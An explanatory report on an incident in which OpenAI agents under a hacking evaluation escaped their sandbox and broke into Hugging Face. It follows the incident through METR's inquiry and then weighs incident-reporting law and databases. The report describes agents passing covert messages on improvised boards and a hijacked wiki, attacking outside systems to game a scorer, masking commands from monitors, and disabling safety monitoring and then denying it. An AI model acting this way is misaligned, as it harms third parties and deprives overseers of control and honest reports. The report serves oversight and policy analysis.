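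In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave messages for each other, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Two of the company's later accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, make it possible to trace how the news spread:

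| Date | Who learned what | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | Its own observation |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team began investigating an internal server that agents had overloaded | The server went down |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | Its own security team |
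| 19 July | OpenAI learned that agents were behaving suspiciously on its own research systems | A security alert |
| 20 July | Both companies learned that the agents behind the attack were probably OpenAI's | They compared evidence |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's blog post |
| 5 August | The public learned that agents had been exchanging messages for two months | A talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference |
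| 26 August | The public learned that a team at OpenAI had noticed this in May | OpenAI's full report |

OpenAI had a warning about six weeks before the attack, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their staff repaired the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had built a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. A law requiring companies to report to the government would not have fixed this, because communication failed between two groups inside OpenAI.

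The victim also found the attack before the company responsible did. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, KQED reports. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked it, as a worried customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, so the companies realised they were probably looking at the same attack.

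OpenAI told the public quickly, the next day, but its first account was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the warnings in May and early July. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Early reports always have gaps, and if OpenAI had waited until it knew everything, other companies would have gone unwarned for five more weeks. But someone who read only the first post would have thought that OpenAI had caught a sudden escape, when its staff had been seeing parts of the problem since May.

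Governments had no better source than the companies' own disclosures. Benifei, a European lawmaker, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高. In the United States, IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* urged Congress to ask whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had found the breach first, and when OpenAI had told Hugging Face. OpenAI chose when to answer these questions, and did so in its August report.

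### METR's inquiry

OpenAI invited METR, the non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, to investigate what the agents had done and why. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail. The three read the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

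They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A company that accepted OpenAI's explanation might have tried to prevent similar attacks by locking the answers away more carefully, but that would not have stopped these agents.

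For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in its draft that this left gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a much broader set. They then sampled 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Few outside reviewers of AI companies have been able to check whether they were seeing most of the evidence.

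OpenAI still controlled much of the inquiry:

- **Dates.** It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- **Questions.** The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or how well the company had investigated and repaired it.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could state whether it thought a removal was important.
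- **The model.** The researchers could not run tests on the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to hand most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges it can't rule out that the model misled the researchers. It found no case of this, but found that the model tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably.

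As a result, the inquiry explains the agents' conduct far better than the company's. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but said little about OpenAI's "organizational failures". METR also admits it worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It stands by its conclusions but says this worry affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

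Aviation handles this problem by using independent accident investigators. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that their work covers test flights as well as certified aircraft, so a manufacturer can't keep them away from a crash by saying that the plane was not yet on sale. Similar investigators for AI could have asked what OpenAI's managers knew in May. The Decoder reports that METR itself has proposed a milder arrangement, in which companies log all such incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. That would make inquiries more regular, but a company with something to hide could decline unless a law required it to take part.

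### The Medicare breach and the German wiki

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

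Hugging Face had found its intruder on its own, but Australia depended on OpenAI to learn that something was wrong. The right remedy for the delay depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it found out only in September, while going through old records, a reporting deadline would have changed nothing, and OpenAI needed better monitoring. If it knew in July, a duty to tell the victim promptly could have saved Australia about two months.

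In another case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. OpenAI had not yet disclosed this publicly, and it confirmed the finding on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's leaders had known for weeks by then. OpenAI also sent the European Commission an incident report, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when it had arrived. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

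#### Voluntary reports

OpenAI has since published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved. It had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 20 October the company described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

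Such reports help other developers search their own records for similar behaviour. One disclosure may also encourage another. Ten days after OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026). Many of these events caused too little damage to trigger a legal duty to report them, so the public would probably never have heard of them otherwise.

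Companies choose which incidents to disclose. If the figures in California's complaint are right, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control in testing. A company that discloses more can also look worse than a rival that discloses nothing, so counting published incidents is a poor way to compare developers.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will add another in 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident".

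| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The state | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
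| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It allows 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for violations of fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

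Arnold and Llerena note that the American laws require little more than a date and a short summary in an incident report. The EU code calls for much more, including a root-cause analysis, the inputs that led to the model's behaviour, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company can send the basic facts first and add the analysis later, which seems sensible given how much OpenAI's understanding changed between July and August.

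#### The Hugging Face case under American law

SB 53 would have required a report if the break-in fitted any one of these four descriptions:

1. **Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.** This did not happen.
2. **A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.** The break-in came nowhere near the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the law's definition of such a risk.
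3. **A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This must happen outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Only the fourth is debatable. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, and an attack on another company was not part of it, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The other two conditions are harder to establish. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and even less clear that the break-in showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

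METR's August report somewhat strengthens the evidence of deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent at some point made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another. All the examples the researchers found were small tests of the technique and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were trying to fool the automatic scorer instead.

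At a hearing on 10 August, 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He may well have been right, because the condition about catastrophic risk is so demanding. But the case illustrates a basic fault in the definition. Officials need the facts of an incident to judge whether it shows a higher risk, and SB 53 requires a company to hand over those facts only if the incident does show one.

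Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. The vetoed bill listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, even if it hurt no one. But it applied only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't help either, because deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition.

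The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Officials could miss an important report among many trivial ones. To avoid this, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a brief notice for a wide range of events and fuller reports only for the worst, or when officials ask. The burden need not be large. If five developers each had 80 losses of control a year, California would receive about eight short notices a week.

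#### The Hugging Face case under the EU code

The break-in fits the EU code's list much better. The five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks, even if no one is injured. A report would have been due by 25 July, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

OpenAI could answer that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never meant to release. Küsters argues that the AI Act's exemption for testing before release probably applies here, though the Commission reads the Act more broadly.

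The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens OpenAI's argument, because OpenAI sells that model to the public. METR estimates that the model accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but its agents also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private test data into a public collection. OpenAI might still call this internal research, since it had switched off some of the safeguards that customers get, but that is harder to argue for a product than for a prototype.

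The starting date matters as much as the deadline. If the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI's public post a day later met every deadline in the table. A team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May, but the agents had caused no obvious damage by then. The Next Web identifies the same gap in the wiki case, where a model behaved in ways nobody intended but caused no measurable harm, and no deadline clearly applied. These are the incidents that regulators would most like to hear about while there is still time to prevent something worse.

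#### What the public gets to see

Neither California nor the EU guarantees the public much information about incidents. California keeps companies' incident reports confidential, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the companies' information, anonymised and combined. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. In Europe, the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but did not publish it.

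Readers of OpenAI's and METR's voluntary reports know far more about the Hugging Face attack than either set of rules would have guaranteed. Mandatory reporting protects the public mainly through officials who read the reports and act on them, so campaign groups and journalists need other sources.

### Public incident databases

The best-known public source is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. It covers all kinds of AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars. An entry starts from a published report:

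1. Someone submits a link, usually to a news article.
2. An editor decides whether it describes an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system involved.
3. If the event is new, it gets a number, a short description, and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims.
4. Later articles about the same event go under the same number.

The numbering passed 1,000 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news from around the world, groups articles that seem to be about the same event, and separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it could have. The software picks up far more events than a few editors could handle, but it may misread an article or record one event as two.

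MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. This saves researchers a lot of work, but the tracker collects no observations of its own, so it will miss any event the database missed.

Editors of these entries often lack basic facts. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two systems for classifying them, and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. For example, an editor who relied on OpenAI's July post about the Hugging Face attack would have recorded the wrong motive and missed the warnings in May.

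#### Why counting entries doesn't measure danger

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before. There are several reasons not to conclude that AI became more dangerous by the same proportion.

The incident count rose 56.4% from 2023 to 2024, but nobody knows the total amount of AI use, so the rise is consistent with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous. Incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% if use had doubled, but risen by about 25% if use had grown by only a quarter.

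The databases also depend on what journalists and companies publish. If reporters become more interested in AI, the number of entries rises even when nothing else changes. Harm in a country with few technology reporters, or in a language the editors don't read, is more likely to go unrecorded. Delays distort the figures too. Someone who counted OpenAI's incidents for June 2026 at the end of that month would have missed the Medicare breach and most of the cases the company published that autumn.

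Finally, there is no natural unit for counting incidents. An editor could record the Hugging Face attack as one entry, or as five by counting the accounts on four other services separately. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control may be based on yet another unit. Two databases can therefore report different totals based on the same facts.

The entries are more useful individually than in aggregate. A company that plans to launch a medical chatbot can look up how earlier ones failed and test for the same faults. A legislator can check whether a proposed definition would have covered real events, as Arnold and Llerena did with the Hugging Face case. If a regulator let researchers see the reports it had received, they could also compare them with public entries to find incidents that a company should have reported but didn't.

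Calculating an incident rate requires the number of incidents and the amount of use from the same source. Developers have both for their own models. A law could require them to report, for example, how many times monitors caught an agent leaving its test environment per million hours of testing. But a company with better monitoring would catch more escapes and appear more dangerous, so regulators would also have to compare the companies' monitoring.

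### NASA's confidential reports

Aviation faced a similar problem with near misses in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

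The FAA, which regulates aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA knows a great deal about aircraft and has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a description of something dangerous.
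2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the person for details.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the person's name on it as proof of filing.
4. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and add the anonymous report to a public database.

People who report get limited protection. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no other violation in the previous five years.

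The system has received more than two million reports. NASA warns users not to calculate rates from them, because reporting is voluntary. Its analysts look for hazards described in the reports, such as a confusing chart or two similar call signs, and a single good description can provide enough information to fix a hazard.

#### What would carry over to AI

Separating the people who collect reports from those who impose penalties is the easiest feature to copy. The EU has not separated them. Its AI Office receives incident reports and also supervises the companies that the Commission can fine. A public testing body would be better suited to collecting reports. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has the technical staff to understand them and no power to fine anyone.

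Engineers at AI companies would need different protection from pilots. A pilot often reports a personal mistake and fears the regulator, while an engineer would more often report what a model did, or what a manager ignored, and would mainly fear the employer. Waiving government penalties would therefore do little for the engineer. The law would need to stop companies from retaliating and from using confidentiality agreements to block reports. It would also need to cover all staff, whereas SB 53's special protection covers only those who work on safety incidents.

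Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without names is hard to trace, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a few technical details could identify the company and perhaps the team. The collecting body could wait until it had similar reports from several companies and publish them together, though it would still have to warn other developers privately about anything urgent.

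Confidential reports could not replace mandatory ones. NASA's system gives no protection for accidents, which separate investigators handle. A break-in at another company is closer to an accident than to a near miss, and if a developer could get immunity for it by reporting it, the developer would have less reason to prevent another.

The system would be most useful for events like the one OpenAI's team saw in late May, which had hurt nobody and had no clear legal deadline for reporting. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. If a neutral body had collected such reports and sent every developer a short warning in June, the people who repaired OpenAI's server on 5 July might have recognised what they were looking at.
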